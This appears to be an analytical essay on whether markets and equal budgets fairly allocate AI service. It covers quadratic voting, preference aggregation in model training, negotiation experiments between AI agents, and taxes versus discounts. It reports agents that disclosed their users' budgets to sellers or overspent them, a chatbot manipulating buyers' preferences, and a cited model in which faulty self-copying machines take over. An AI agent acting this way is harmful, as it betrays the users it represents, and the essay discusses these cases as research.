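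A problem that is harder to solve, which economists call *hold-up*, arises when one side has to spend money before the price is settled and the other side can then take advantage. A delivery company would face this problem if it built its depot before agreeing on a fee for the street. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that hold-up persisted between two leading models that were each trying to maximise profit, even with a type of contract meant to prevent it.

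The hardest cases are those in which many people must all agree. In Krier's example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building needs the consent of every homeowner. To stop any one owner from holding out for an excessive payment, each would privately enter the least they would accept, and software would turn the entries into a single offer with a common payment. Krier says owners couldn't increase their own payment by inflating their number.

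That is true for most of the owners, but not for the one whose asking price sets the payment. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000, the tenth would accept $20,000, and the developer would pay up to $250,000 in all. Every owner is paid the same amount, so the payment has to be at least $20,000. If the tenth owner asks for $25,000, everyone gets $25,000, and the developer still agrees because the total is $250,000.

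The software could remove this temptation by having the developer name a total in advance, then dividing it equally among the owners. But if the developer would pay no more than $150,000, each share is at most $15,000 and the tenth owner refuses. The project then fails, although the owners needed only $110,000 in total. The temptation to overstate a cost is the reverse of Samuelson's problem, in which people understate a benefit.

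To discourage absurd demands, Krier would tax owners on whatever price they claim, so that naming $10 million becomes expensive. He would also make any group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose by it, such as those who would have lived there. This could work, but it transfers part of the right to refuse from the owners to others, so it is another political choice about who starts with what.

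*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a case where bargaining fails even if it costs nothing. In its model, a company that replaces workers with AI reduces sales across its industry, because workers who lose their pay buy less. With ten companies, each bears a tenth of the lost sales its layoffs cause, and its rivals bear the rest. Workers' agents can negotiate severance pay, but they can't bargain over losses that fall on rival companies. A pact among eight of the ten would still leave out a fifth of the damage, and each member could earn more by breaking it. The proposed solution is a tax on each automated task. The model covers a single industry, and layoffs on the necessary scale had not happened when the paper appeared. Still, its logic would apply to any harm that AI users spread thinly over many others.

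Some harms can't be priced. Krier accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and he leaves such dangers to the state. A model's refusal to help that person should therefore be required by law, however much somebody would pay to remove it.

### Payment or equal votes

For everything else, Krier leaves some matters to payment and others to equal votes, including the character of a neighbourhood. But his example of the developer with the ugly building also concerns the character of a neighbourhood, and there he calls it "a simple matter of economics" and lets the developer buy the owners out.

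If a majority could vote the building down, the developer's money would be useless, but if each owner can sell consent, a rich developer can usually get the building by paying enough, and tenants who own nothing have no consent to sell. So it matters which questions are settled by payment and which by vote. That division itself needs a vote, because letting people pay to move a question from one side to the other would defeat its purpose.

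Payment seems suited to deciding how fast a shared model works and how long its tasks run. Voting seems better suited to deciding how the model describes a disputed election or whether it tells people they are talking to a machine, because a customer who pays for a different answer changes what other people are told.

### Equal budgets of votes

An ordinary vote doesn't show how much people care. Under *quadratic voting*, everyone gets the same budget of vote credits and can buy several votes on one question, but *n* votes cost *n*² credits, so two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100. The price of each extra vote rises roughly in proportion to the number already bought, so a person who cares three times as much will buy about three times as many votes.

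Suppose 60 users mildly prefer that a model volunteer its opinions, and buy one vote each. Another 40 strongly object and buy four votes each, which costs each of them 16 credits. The objectors win 160 to 60, but they would lose 60 to 40 under one person, one vote. If every vote cost one credit, people would tend to spend their whole budget on the question they cared about most, so the totals would be a poor measure of how strongly they felt.

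*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that only the quadratic price gives efficient decisions whatever people's valuations are, provided that no voter can affect the price of influence. It also lists ways the method fails. When some voters know more than others about which option is better for everyone, the rising price can lead the well-informed to abstain, and the result may be worse than with a constant price. Fake accounts are also a serious problem. One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, or 20 by splitting the credits evenly across four accounts. Bribing three friends to spend the credits has the same effect, and quadratic voting is more vulnerable to this kind of collusion than voting at a constant price.

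Equal vote credits extend the equal-budget market to public matters. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) gives each person a budget of "influence" that is worthless unless spent, and the resulting market corresponds to one with Lindahl's personal prices. In *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) prove that when a group chooses among a limited number of options, an equilibrium with personal prices and equal incomes always exists and is efficient. So a society could in principle set fair budgets for influencing a shared model's behavior too, and let people spend them. People understating how much they care would still be a problem. The limit that Tokarski found with ordinary goods also remains, since a person with a lot at stake in ten questions gets the same credits as someone who cares about only one.

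*Quadratic funding* applies a similar idea to money. The organiser adds up the square roots of people's contributions to a project and squares the total to find how much the project receives. If the three users who want a more honest model give 1 each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1)² = 9, which is what it costs. The users pay 3, and a matching fund pays the other 6. A single contributor who gave 3 would receive no match.

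The formula offsets the incentive to give too little. When three people have each given $1, one more dollar from any of them raises the funding by about $3. Each therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth a third of a dollar to them, which makes it worth a full dollar to the three together, as efficiency requires. But someone has to pay for the matching fund, and the result is efficient only if contributors ignore their own share of that payment. One person can also raise the funding from $3 to $9 by splitting a $3 contribution across three false identities.

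*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes using this formula to govern AI agents already at work, with the matching fund subsidising compute. It also draws on schemes that let people contribute money against a project as well as for it. Funding decisions about model conduct need something like this, because plain quadratic funding counts the people who want a behaviour but not those it would harm.

### Many preferences in one model

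Developers already combine many people's preferences into one model, but they don't give anyone a budget. They often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answer people choose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this training as a form of voting and argues that it shares well-known faults of voting rules. The training may override a majority, and near-copies of an option can change the result.

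Both faults appear in a small example. Five people compare two answers to a question, and three prefer A while two prefer B. They then consider a third answer, C, which is a slightly worse version of B.

| | Three people's ranking | Two people's ranking | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | First | Last | 6 |
| Answer B | Second | First | 7 |
| Answer C | Last | Second | 2 |

When every person compares every pair, B wins the most comparisons, mainly because everyone prefers it to a poor copy of it. A training method that scores answers by how often they win would therefore favour B, even though three out of five people prefer A. An interest group could exploit this by submitting weak versions of the answer it wants to promote.

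*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites work on other rules, including *maximal lotteries*. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with the odds set so that no rival would beat the pick more often than it lost to it. If one answer wins a majority against every other, the lottery always picks it, so it would choose A here, with or without the copy. When opinion is evenly divided, different users could get different answers, and no group would have to lose every time.

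These rules count how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If the three who chose A hardly cared and the other two cared a great deal, quadratic voting might rightly choose B. A developer could give its raters vote credits to show how much they care, but it would then have to stop them from pooling the credits. It would also have to choose the raters. People who never use the model but are affected by it, as the child with asthma is by the trucks, would have a say only if the developer included them.

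## Does a fair start stay fair once AI agents trade?

The second welfare theorem describes a single round of trade from budgets that the government has set. But people trade again the next day with whatever they have left, and a growing number may leave the trading to AI agents. Some agents will be better than others, and small differences in people's gains can add up over the years until the budgets are no longer fair.

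### Stronger agents get better terms

In a competitive equilibrium, skilled and unskilled buyers pay the same price. When AI agents negotiate each deal separately, skill affects the price.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

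A comparison of 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part shows what a weak agent costs its user. Against DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, buyers who used one of three weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than buyers who used DeepSeek-R1 themselves. Sellers who used the weaker models received 6.9% to 14.1% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly describe property sales, and 2% of that average is nearly $30,000.

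The agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. This is partly because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. But some agents told the seller their budget, and the seller then asked for that amount even when it was above the list price. If real agents behaved like this, part of any grant to poorer buyers would end up with sellers. Agents for poorer buyers also sometimes overspent. The worst model accepted prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases, and only when the budget was below the retail price.

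Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 in December 2025 and let Claude agents trade their belongings, with no human approving the deals. In two of the four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

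This was close to an equal-budget market, since everyone began with the same cash but different belongings. In the run that counted, the average person sold 2.7 things and bought 2.7. At that rate, a weaker agent cost its user about $14, or 14% of the starting budget.

The users didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. Perhaps a few dollars were too little to care about. But people who can't see such a loss won't complain or switch to a better agent, even when the sums are larger.

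The more capable agent doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how well a product would sell had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. Among models from the same company, the stronger one did better. Against the same seller, GPT-5.2 kept 37.9% of the gains from the deal as a buyer and the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%. This advantage could disappear when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to its rivals' strongest models.

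Stronger models reliably increased the total gains. The top models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest tier 91.0%. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top models never did. A government that gave everyone a strong agent would protect people from deals that lose them money, but one side might still get more of the gains if the agents came from different companies.

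### Patience and urgency

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the split depended most on how much the instructions said each agent would lose by waiting. This factor explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. Bargaining theory has predicted such an effect since Ariel Rubinstein's work in 1982.

Suppose Maria and her landlord could both gain by settling, for a total of $1,000, and they take turns making offers. Each round of delay reduces what Maria would get by 20%, because her deadline is close, and what the landlord would get by 5%. Each only has to offer the other slightly more than the other would get by waiting a round and making a counteroffer. If the landlord makes the first offer, he gets $833 and she gets $167. If Maria goes first, she gets $208.

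An equal budget and an equally good agent wouldn't change this if her urgency comes from her situation. She could tell her agent to act as if she were in no hurry, which is easy and might work if the landlord's agent believed it. But the landlord can do the same. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that if everyone can choose how stubborn their agent is, this may cause a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

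### What equal budgets can't equalise

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, sort the differences between people's agents into three kinds.

- *Availability* is whether a person can use an agent at all. It depends on price, on whether companies offer the agent where the person lives, on language, and on knowing how to use it.
- *Quality* covers how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which databases and services it can connect to.
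- *Quantity* is how many agents a person can run at once. A landlord could put one on every tenant's file and have each try several legal arguments in parallel.

Several ordinary agents that work in different ways may beat one excellent agent. Adding near-identical copies of one agent helps much less.

Equal budgets would remove differences that come from price, but people would still differ in how well they can supervise an agent, and a company could still keep an agent out of its booking system. Sharp and colleagues point out that cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions control many of the connections between agents and other systems. People with few alternatives also depend more on their agents, so the same breakdown hurts them more.

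Equal budgets could lead people to waste money on agents. Suppose two people trade with each other, and a premium agent costs 20 more than a basic one. If only one of them has it, that person gains 30 at the other's expense. Each person is then 10 better off buying the premium agent whatever the other does, because spending the extra 20 either gains 30 or prevents a loss of 30. So both buy one, their advantages cancel out, and each person is 20 poorer than if neither had bought one.

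Hadfield and Koh make the general point that an agent's value depends on which agents other people have. The theorem assumes there are no such external effects. But the example is too pessimistic if premium agents also find gains that basic ones miss, as Liang and Xu's did.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials could work in a market with many buyers and sellers, but they don't help Maria, who can't choose a landlord with a weaker agent. The paper also says that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents working for users could reduce that power. Whether agents make the world more or less equal therefore depends partly on how unequal bargaining is without them, which the negotiation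 experiments didn't measure.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

An agent that negotiates well can still buy things its user doesn't want. In Anthropic's office market, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. An agent then traded for them. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

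According to Hadfield and Koh, such mistakes leave a person with a worse bundle at the going prices, and may also stop prices from reflecting what people want. The economy of Ana and Ben, who start with equal budgets, shows both harms.

| | Agents follow their users' wishes | Agents make random mistakes | All agents lean towards AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of budget spent on service, Ana | 60% | 50% or 70% | 70% |
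| Share of budget spent on service, Ben | 20% | 10% or 30% | 30% |
| Price of a unit of service | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Ana's service and other goods | 75 and 33.3 | 62.5 and 41.7, or 87.5 and 25 | 70 and 30 |
| Ben's service and other goods | 25 and 66.7 | 12.5 and 75, or 37.5 and 58.3 | 30 and 70 |

Random mistakes cancel out in the price. Each person still gets a worse bundle, which harms them about as much as losing 2% to 4% of their budget.

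The government first makes Ana's and Ben's budgets equal. When all the agents are then biased in the same direction, the price of service rises by half, although nobody wants it more than before. Ana, who has to buy service with her other goods, ends up with less of both, a loss equal to about 8% of her budget. Ben, who sells service, ends up with more of both.

Hadfield and Koh find that prices stay sound if markets are large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Markets for everyday goods are often large. But the mistakes are much less likely to be independent if most agents run on a few models, or if a company that sells compute also supplies the agents that decide how much compute to buy.

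Perrier, in a paper on the first welfare theorem, puts the most one person can lose at given prices at twice the largest error their agent makes in scoring the bundles they can afford. If every score is within 5 points of the user's actual well-being, the agent may score the best bundle 5 points too low and a poorer one 5 points too high, and so choose something up to 10 points worse than the best. Applying this limit requires measuring the agent's goal and the user's well-being on the same scale, and nobody has a good way to do that for a chatbot. Perrier suggests legal liability, audits and disclosure of how developers trained the agent.

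AI agents' mistakes can occasionally help consumers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' errors change demand so that sellers charge less, and consumers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the errors. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a model by Ely and Szentes with a much worse possible outcome. In that model, AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself, and some faulty machines copy themselves faster than others. If buyers can't tell which machines are faulty, those machines take over, and people eventually consume nothing, however fair their budgets are.

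### Nobody may change people's minds between the transfer and the trade

So far people's wants have stayed fixed and only their agents have gone wrong. In a second paper, Perrier asks what the second welfare theorem requires in an economy where AI systems could also change what people want. The outcome to be reached includes rights over one's own choices as well as goods. The standard proof can certify that prices, transfers and rights will bring that outcome about only if seven conditions hold. In plain words:

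1. The levels of well-being that the economy can achieve leave room for a separating plane at the intended outcome. Convexity ensures this, and a very large population can sometimes do the same job.
2. Institutions have settled whose welfare counts, including whether that of any AI system does.
3. The law directly protects any right that no amount of goods could replace.
4. If an AI system's preferences change with the context, a stable rule says which of them to use.
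5. After the government makes the transfers and before people trade, nobody can change other people's preferences in a way that would alter what they buy, unless prices, compensation or rules cover it.
6. Prices or rules cover AI systems that rewrite, copy or merge themselves, unless this makes no difference to the outcome.
7. Regulators can tell the intended outcome from one that only looks like it.

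The fifth condition matters most for the separation reply. A government has to calculate the transfers from what people want at the time. Suppose it wants Ana to have 75 units of service and 33.3 of other goods, and correctly gives her and Ben half of everything each. Before they trade, a company's chatbot persuades Ben's group to spend 40% of their money on service instead of 20%. The price of service rises from 0.67 to 1, and Ana ends up with 60 units of service and 40 of other goods. This is about 6% worse for her, even though nobody tried to persuade her.

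Manipulation, unlike pollution, changes how its victims judge their own well-being. Ben's new bundle is the best he can afford according to his new preferences, so he would say he is satisfied with it.

The condition allows people to learn for themselves and respond to public information. It excludes only changes that someone else causes and that are neither compensated nor regulated. In practice the line would be hard to draw, because an accurate advertisement also changes what people buy, and is meant to.

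Perrier proves that the conditions are necessary for the standard construction with a separating plane, but doesn't prove that they are sufficient. The theorem explicitly allows that another method might support the intended outcome without them. The fifth condition is also stricter than the outcome requires. It rules out the ability to manipulate, but trading would still go as the government planned if nobody used that ability.

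The theorem also assumes that the economy has at least one AI system whose abilities, on some important tasks, far exceed what institutions can check and respond to. This is hard to reconcile with the seventh condition, which requires institutions to detect any deviation that matters. The two could both hold if the AI system's advantage lay in tasks where institutions don't need to detect deviations, but anyone who expects AI that capable should also expect institutions to have trouble checking it.

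Someone who thinks AI systems will remain tools can drop several of the conditions, and if people's rights and preferences are also secure, the classical theorem applies again. But the warning about manipulation doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a very good salesman could break the fifth condition.

### Chamberlain's ticket money

Even if the agents work perfectly and nobody manipulates anyone, budgets will drift apart because people save different amounts, take different risks and have different luck. Imperfect agents would speed this up. A household that spends $30,000 a year and pays 2% more than its neighbour for everything loses about $600 a year. If the neighbour invests that $600 each year at 5%, the neighbour is about $40,000 ahead after 30 years and can afford a better agent.

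The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a society should not correct differences that arise from free exchange. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to start from whatever distribution they think is fairest, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. Over a season a million people willingly pay it, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. They were entitled to their money and chose to spend it on watching him, so Nozick sees nothing unjust in the result. To restore equal shares, a government would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back. He concluded that no society can maintain a favoured pattern of holdings without continuous interference in people's lives.

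This makes the separation reply harder to defend. If spending is a fair guide once budgets are fair, then Chamberlain got his fortune fairly and can fairly outbid everyone for AI service next season. A defender who wants another transfer has to explain why the outcome of fair trades from fair budgets needs correcting.

One explanation is that the fans' choices affect other people. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Chamberlain's wealth may give him power over people who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born. Another explanation is that the fans knew what they were paying and why, whereas users of the weaker agent in Anthropic's market ended up poorer without knowing or choosing it. Nozick could reply that people have always differed in how well they haggle, and that a bad bargain isn't a fraud. That reply is weaker when neither side understands how its own agent reached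 the deal.

### Rawls's answer, and what it costs

Another American philosopher, John Rawls, gave a more general explanation in his essay *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977). He accepted that each deal may be fair on its own, but argued that the results of many fair deals can build up until people no longer meet on fair terms, even though nobody did anything wrong or could have foreseen the total effect. Individuals can't prevent this by behaving well, so Rawls thought institutions such as taxes on income and inheritance were needed to maintain what he called *background justice*.

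These rules are public and apply to everyone, and within them people can spend as they like. Officials don't judge particular deals, as Nozick feared they would. If the law taxes large incomes, Chamberlain and his fans know that before they sign or buy anything, and he was never entitled to the full $250,000. Rawls also didn't require equal shares or any exact pattern at each moment.

His answer addresses the charge of constant meddling better than the question of incentives. A single unexpected transfer of existing wealth is close to lump-sum, because people can't go back and save less, but rules that people know in advance affect what they do.

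If a country of ten million people equalised everyone's wealth every 30 years, someone who saved an extra $1,000 shortly before the date would have to share it with everyone else and would keep a hundredth of a cent. Almost nobody would save. The government could promise to equalise wealth only once, but people would know that in 30 years it would have the same reasons to do it again. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed more generally that a policy that is best once people have made their decisions may be bad if they see it coming.

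In theory, one transfer is enough if there are markets for future goods. But those markets don't help people who aren't yet born, who will grow up in families with unequal wealth. A government could give every child a grant just for being born, so that nothing the child did would change its size, but the parents' generation would still have to pay for it.

Korinek and Lockwood's steady tax on purchases does less damage because it can continue every year without discouraging saving. It mainly evens out what people consume, so a billionaire who spends little would pay little and could use the rest of the fortune in other ways.

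### Wealth that buys the rules

One of those ways is to influence the government that makes the transfers. The theorem assumes that nothing that happens in the market affects this government's decisions. In *Economics versus Politics* (2013), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson criticise economic advice that relies on this assumption. They argue that a policy changes who earns what, income affects who has political power, and the powerful then choose the next policy. A reform that makes the economy more efficient today can therefore lead to worse policies later, especially if it strengthens groups that are already dominant.

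Their examples include trade unions, which may raise wages above the competitive level but have also been a political counterweight to employers. Weakening unions could remove an inefficiency but also some of the pressure that keeps incomes more equal. They also discuss Russia in the 1990s, where economists saw rapid privatisation as a way to build a market economy. It created a small group of very rich owners and a political backlash, which helped bring an authoritarian government to power.

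Suppose a society can sell AI service by unrestricted auction, which produces a total income of 140, with 100 going to the owners of AI companies and 40 to everyone else. It can also restrict the auction, which produces 120, with 70 going to the owners and 50 to everyone else. The government plans to split the income equally afterwards. If it does, the unrestricted auction is better for both groups, because each gets 70 instead of 60. But suppose the owners can block the transfer whenever they hold more than two thirds of all income. Under the unrestricted auction they hold 71% and block it, so everyone else gets 40. Under the restricted auction they hold 58% and can't block it, so everyone else gets 60.

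The conclusion depends on that threshold, and evidence on how much political power wealth brings is mixed. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002. They found that the views of rich Americans and business groups substantially influenced policy, and that average citizens' views had almost no influence after controlling for those of the other groups. But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) examined the same data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. The data also predate AI agents.

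Sharp and colleagues expect that rich groups could use large numbers of agents to run influence campaigns or flood public consultations. They add that ordinary people's groups could use agents to draft proposals and organise campaigns that they can't now afford. Which groups gain more influence will depend partly on the same differences in the quality and number of agents that affect bargaining over prices.

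If wealth can block transfers, their timing matters. Rawls preferred to spread ownership of assets and skills widely at the start of each period, instead of topping up low incomes at the end. Broad ownership is also easier to defend politically. A yearly tax on a few large fortunes has to survive every attempt by their owners to repeal it. If millions of people hold shares, no small group has as much money to spend on politics, and taking the shares back would anger millions of voters. This works only while people keep their shares, and many Russians didn't keep their privatisation vouchers.

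## Should AI service follow spending while budgets remain unequal?

Governments have not made the transfers that the separation reply depends on, and in the meantime AI companies must decide whose work their chips will do. Under the division-of-labour version of the reply, the companies may sell to whoever pays, because governments should handle fairness through taxes. The best support for this is economists' work on why redistributing through prices is less efficient than redistributing through taxes.

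### The case for leaving it to taxes

Suppose an AI company tries to be fair by charging every customer 1% of their income for the same plan, which costs $20 a month to run. An accountant earning $10,000 a month would pay $100. If the plan were worth $60 to her, she would go without it, even though that is three times its cost. She already pays 30% income tax, so the pricing would also raise what she loses from each extra dollar she earns to 31 cents. If the government raised the income tax to 31% instead, that would discourage work just as much, but it would leave the price of the plan at $20.

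Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, made this argument about courts. In their main example, accidents cost everyone $1,000 a year on average under an efficient legal rule. If a court sets damages by income instead, the poorest people gain $500 and people earning $100,000 lose $1,000. This wastes $250 per person on average, because rich people take too much care and poor people too little. The government could keep the efficient rule and make the income tax steeper, so that it takes from the rich and gives to the poor exactly what the court's rule did. Everyone would have the same income and the same reason to work as under the court's rule, and the government would have an extra $250 per person to hand out, so everybody could gain.

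Kaplow and Shavell rank a tax on a particular good between an income tax and a redistributive liability rule. A tax on yachts discourages rich people from buying yachts as well as from working, so it is worse than an income tax. It is better than a liability rule that makes yacht owners pay more than the harm they cause, because it doesn't also lead them to sail with too much care.

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz had reached a similar conclusion about the prices of goods in 1976. Their reasoning applies to Esther, who can earn 100 in a week, and Frank, who can earn 40. The government could move only 22.5 from her to him, because beyond that she would do better by working two days and claiming his grant. Suppose it also subsidised the AI service that Frank buys. If Esther shares Frank's tastes, on his income she would buy what he buys, and the subsidy would be worth as much to her as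 to him. Posing as Frank would be just as tempting as before, and both would buy some service worth less to them than it cost. So a government with a well-designed income tax gains nothing from the subsidy, as long as working more or less doesn't change which goods people prefer.

### What changes when tastes differ

The argument fails if Esther's tastes differ from Frank's. Suppose Frank buys 2 units of AI service a week and Esther would buy 10, even if she had his income. Suppose also that the government taxes service at 0.5 a unit and raises Frank's grant by 1 to cover his tax. If Esther posed as Frank, she would get the extra 1 but pay 5 in tax, so posing would be worth 4 less to her. The government could then move 24.5 to Frank instead of 22.5, minus a small loss because the tax discourages some purchases. Emmanuel Saez worked out in 2002 when such a tax can help.

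This is a reason to tax AI service rather than make it cheaper. People whose jobs include tasks AI can help with are more likely to pay for it, and many of those jobs are well paid, so Esther may well be a typical heavy user.

*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions under which a government needs only an income tax and ordinary markets.

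- An extra dollar is worth the same to two people who can earn equally well, whatever their tastes.
- Society cares about how well people can earn and not about what they want to buy.
- People's tastes reveal nothing about how well they can earn.

If any of the three assumptions fails, changing prices can improve on the income tax alone. The first is the least plausible. Maria's neighbour, who needs medicine, a car repair and a lease checked, has more use for a dollar than a healthy person with the same wage.

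Doligalski and colleagues find that when poor people can't cut their other spending below a minimum, the best policy is to tax income, subsidise small purchases of the good, and tax large ones. If the government cares only about people who can't work, it should charge heavy users the price a monopolist would choose. This resembles a chatbot with a free version and a large profit margin on heavy use. But in the model that margin helps to pay for the subsidy, whereas in an AI company the owners decide where it goes.

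### If the taxes never come

Both arguments compare two policies that the same government could adopt. But an AI company can't raise the income tax to 31%. It can choose whether to offer a discount, and the discount isn't worse than nothing just because a tax would be better.

Kaplow and Shavell consider the complaint that legislatures tax too little. They set aside what courts should do about it, and add that a court could hardly redistribute much without the legislature noticing. Neither remark helps an AI company. A legislature that notices a company offering cheap chatbot accounts to poor people has no obvious reason to stop it.

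Some of their practical points do apply to company discounts. They observe that a legal rule redistributes only among the few people who end up in lawsuits, and a discount likewise reaches only the company's own customers. They also note that prices adjust when the two sides have a contract. If a company funded discounts by charging rich customers more than it costs to serve them, rivals would try to take those customers away, so it could continue only while it had some power over prices.

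The division-of-labour version therefore depends on whether the taxes exist. It is a good argument in a country that already redistributes about as much as it can without discouraging too much work. In a country that could easily do more, it gives a company a reason to support higher taxes. A company that lobbies against those taxes while using them as an excuse has no defence.

### Two units of service and four people

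Suppose a company has two units of AI service and four people each want one. Two of them are rich and would get benefits of 10 and 4. The other two are poor and would get benefits of 12 and 6. A dollar is worth 1 to a rich person and 4 to a poor one, so the poor people would pay at most $3 and $1.50.

If the company sells at 3.5, both rich people buy, and their benefits add up to 14. A lottery would give each person an even chance, for an average total of 16. Someone who knew all the benefits would give the units to the people who gain 10 and 12, for a total of 22.

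On these figures, selling is the worst of the three. But a sale brings in 7, and the comparison leaves out the effects of that money.

| Who gets the 7 that the buyers pay | Total well-being |
|---|---|
| The company's owners, if they are rich | 14 |
| All four people equally | 24.5 |
| The two poor people | 35 |

When all four share the money, each gets 1.75, which is worth 7 to each poor person. The rich buyers end up with 10.5 in total and the poor people with 14. So selling and sharing the money beats even the perfect allocation. Kaplow and Shavell would expect this, since cash is more useful to the poor people than the service is.

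The example also shows how much tax the division-of-labour version needs. If the government takes a share of the receipts and divides it equally among the four, selling matches the lottery when that share reaches 19%, and matches the perfect allocation at 76%. These figures assume that no money is lost in redistribution. If a third is lost, which is the low end of Nathaniel Hendren's estimates, selling needs a 43% tax to match the lottery. If half is lost, selling can't match the lottery at any tax rate.

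The result depends on valuing a poor person's dollar at 4. If everyone's dollar were valued at 1, willingness to pay would equal benefit, and the units would go to the people who gain 12 and 10. If poor people's dollars are worth only a little more than other people's, selling the units is probably the better choice.

### Why half a market is no safe default

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for efficiency can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse. So a defender of prices can't assume that, without fair budgets, it is still better to meet as many of the theorem's other conditions as possible.

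Suppose a human tutor's time costs 20, and taxes on the tutor's earnings raise the price to 30. An equally good AI tutor costs 22 to run and carries no tax. A family picks the AI, so society uses 22 in resources for tutoring it could have had for 20. A tax of 10 on the AI tutor would correct this family's choice. But a second family, which has no human tutor nearby and values the AI tutor at 25, would then go without it and lose a net benefit of 3. Whether the tax helps depends on how many families of each kind there are.

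Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, works through an example of this problem in a simple economy with three goods. If one good carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, abolishing a tax of up to 9.6% on a second good lowers total well-being. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing a tax of up to 61% on the second good lowers it.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who know very little should follow the textbook rule in each market. Lipsey answers that Ng's own assumptions support keeping the status quo, whatever it is, and that no general rule holds under more realistic assumptions. Lipsey's reasoning also applies to a company that gives up prices because budgets are unfair, which would need some evidence about its customers before it could expect to do better.

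### When a price finds the people in need

In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), Weitzman worked out what that evidence would be. He compared a market price with an equal ration. His standard was what each person would buy if all incomes were the same, the allocation that the conditional version of the separation reply treats as fair.

Suppose that, with equal incomes, half the people would buy 8 units of something and half would buy 2. An equal ration of 5 leaves everyone 3 units away from their ideal amount. With unequal incomes, a market gives rich people too much and poor people too little. The market still comes closer to the ideal than the ration if income shifts each person's purchase by 2 units, but not if it shifts each purchase by 4. In Weitzman's model, the market does better than the ration when more than half of the variation in purchases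 is among people with the same income.

Ordinary AI subscriptions seem to pass this test easily. If 3.65% of the richer half of the population and 2.15% of the poorer half subscribed, which roughly matches the card payments that Egan and colleagues studied, income would explain about 0.2% of the variation in who subscribes. An equal ration would send most of the service to people who have shown little interest in it.

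But Weitzman infers people's need from what they buy compared with others on the same income, and people who have never tried a strong model may not know what they need. He also notes that a higher price strengthens the case for rationing, because income then matters more. Most households can afford a $20 plan but not an agent that uses $450 of tokens on one court case, and for that kind of service the test could easily favor rationing.

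Weitzman warns that what happens to the buyers' money "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He accepts that, in principle, a market with the right transfers beats any ration, but he thinks this is of little use to policymakers because the people who lose are "practically never" compensated.

### Why an organisation can't favour low bidders

In the four-person example, the two highest bidders would gain 7 each on average, and the two lowest would gain 9. A company might therefore want to favour low bids, but if it did, everyone would bid low.

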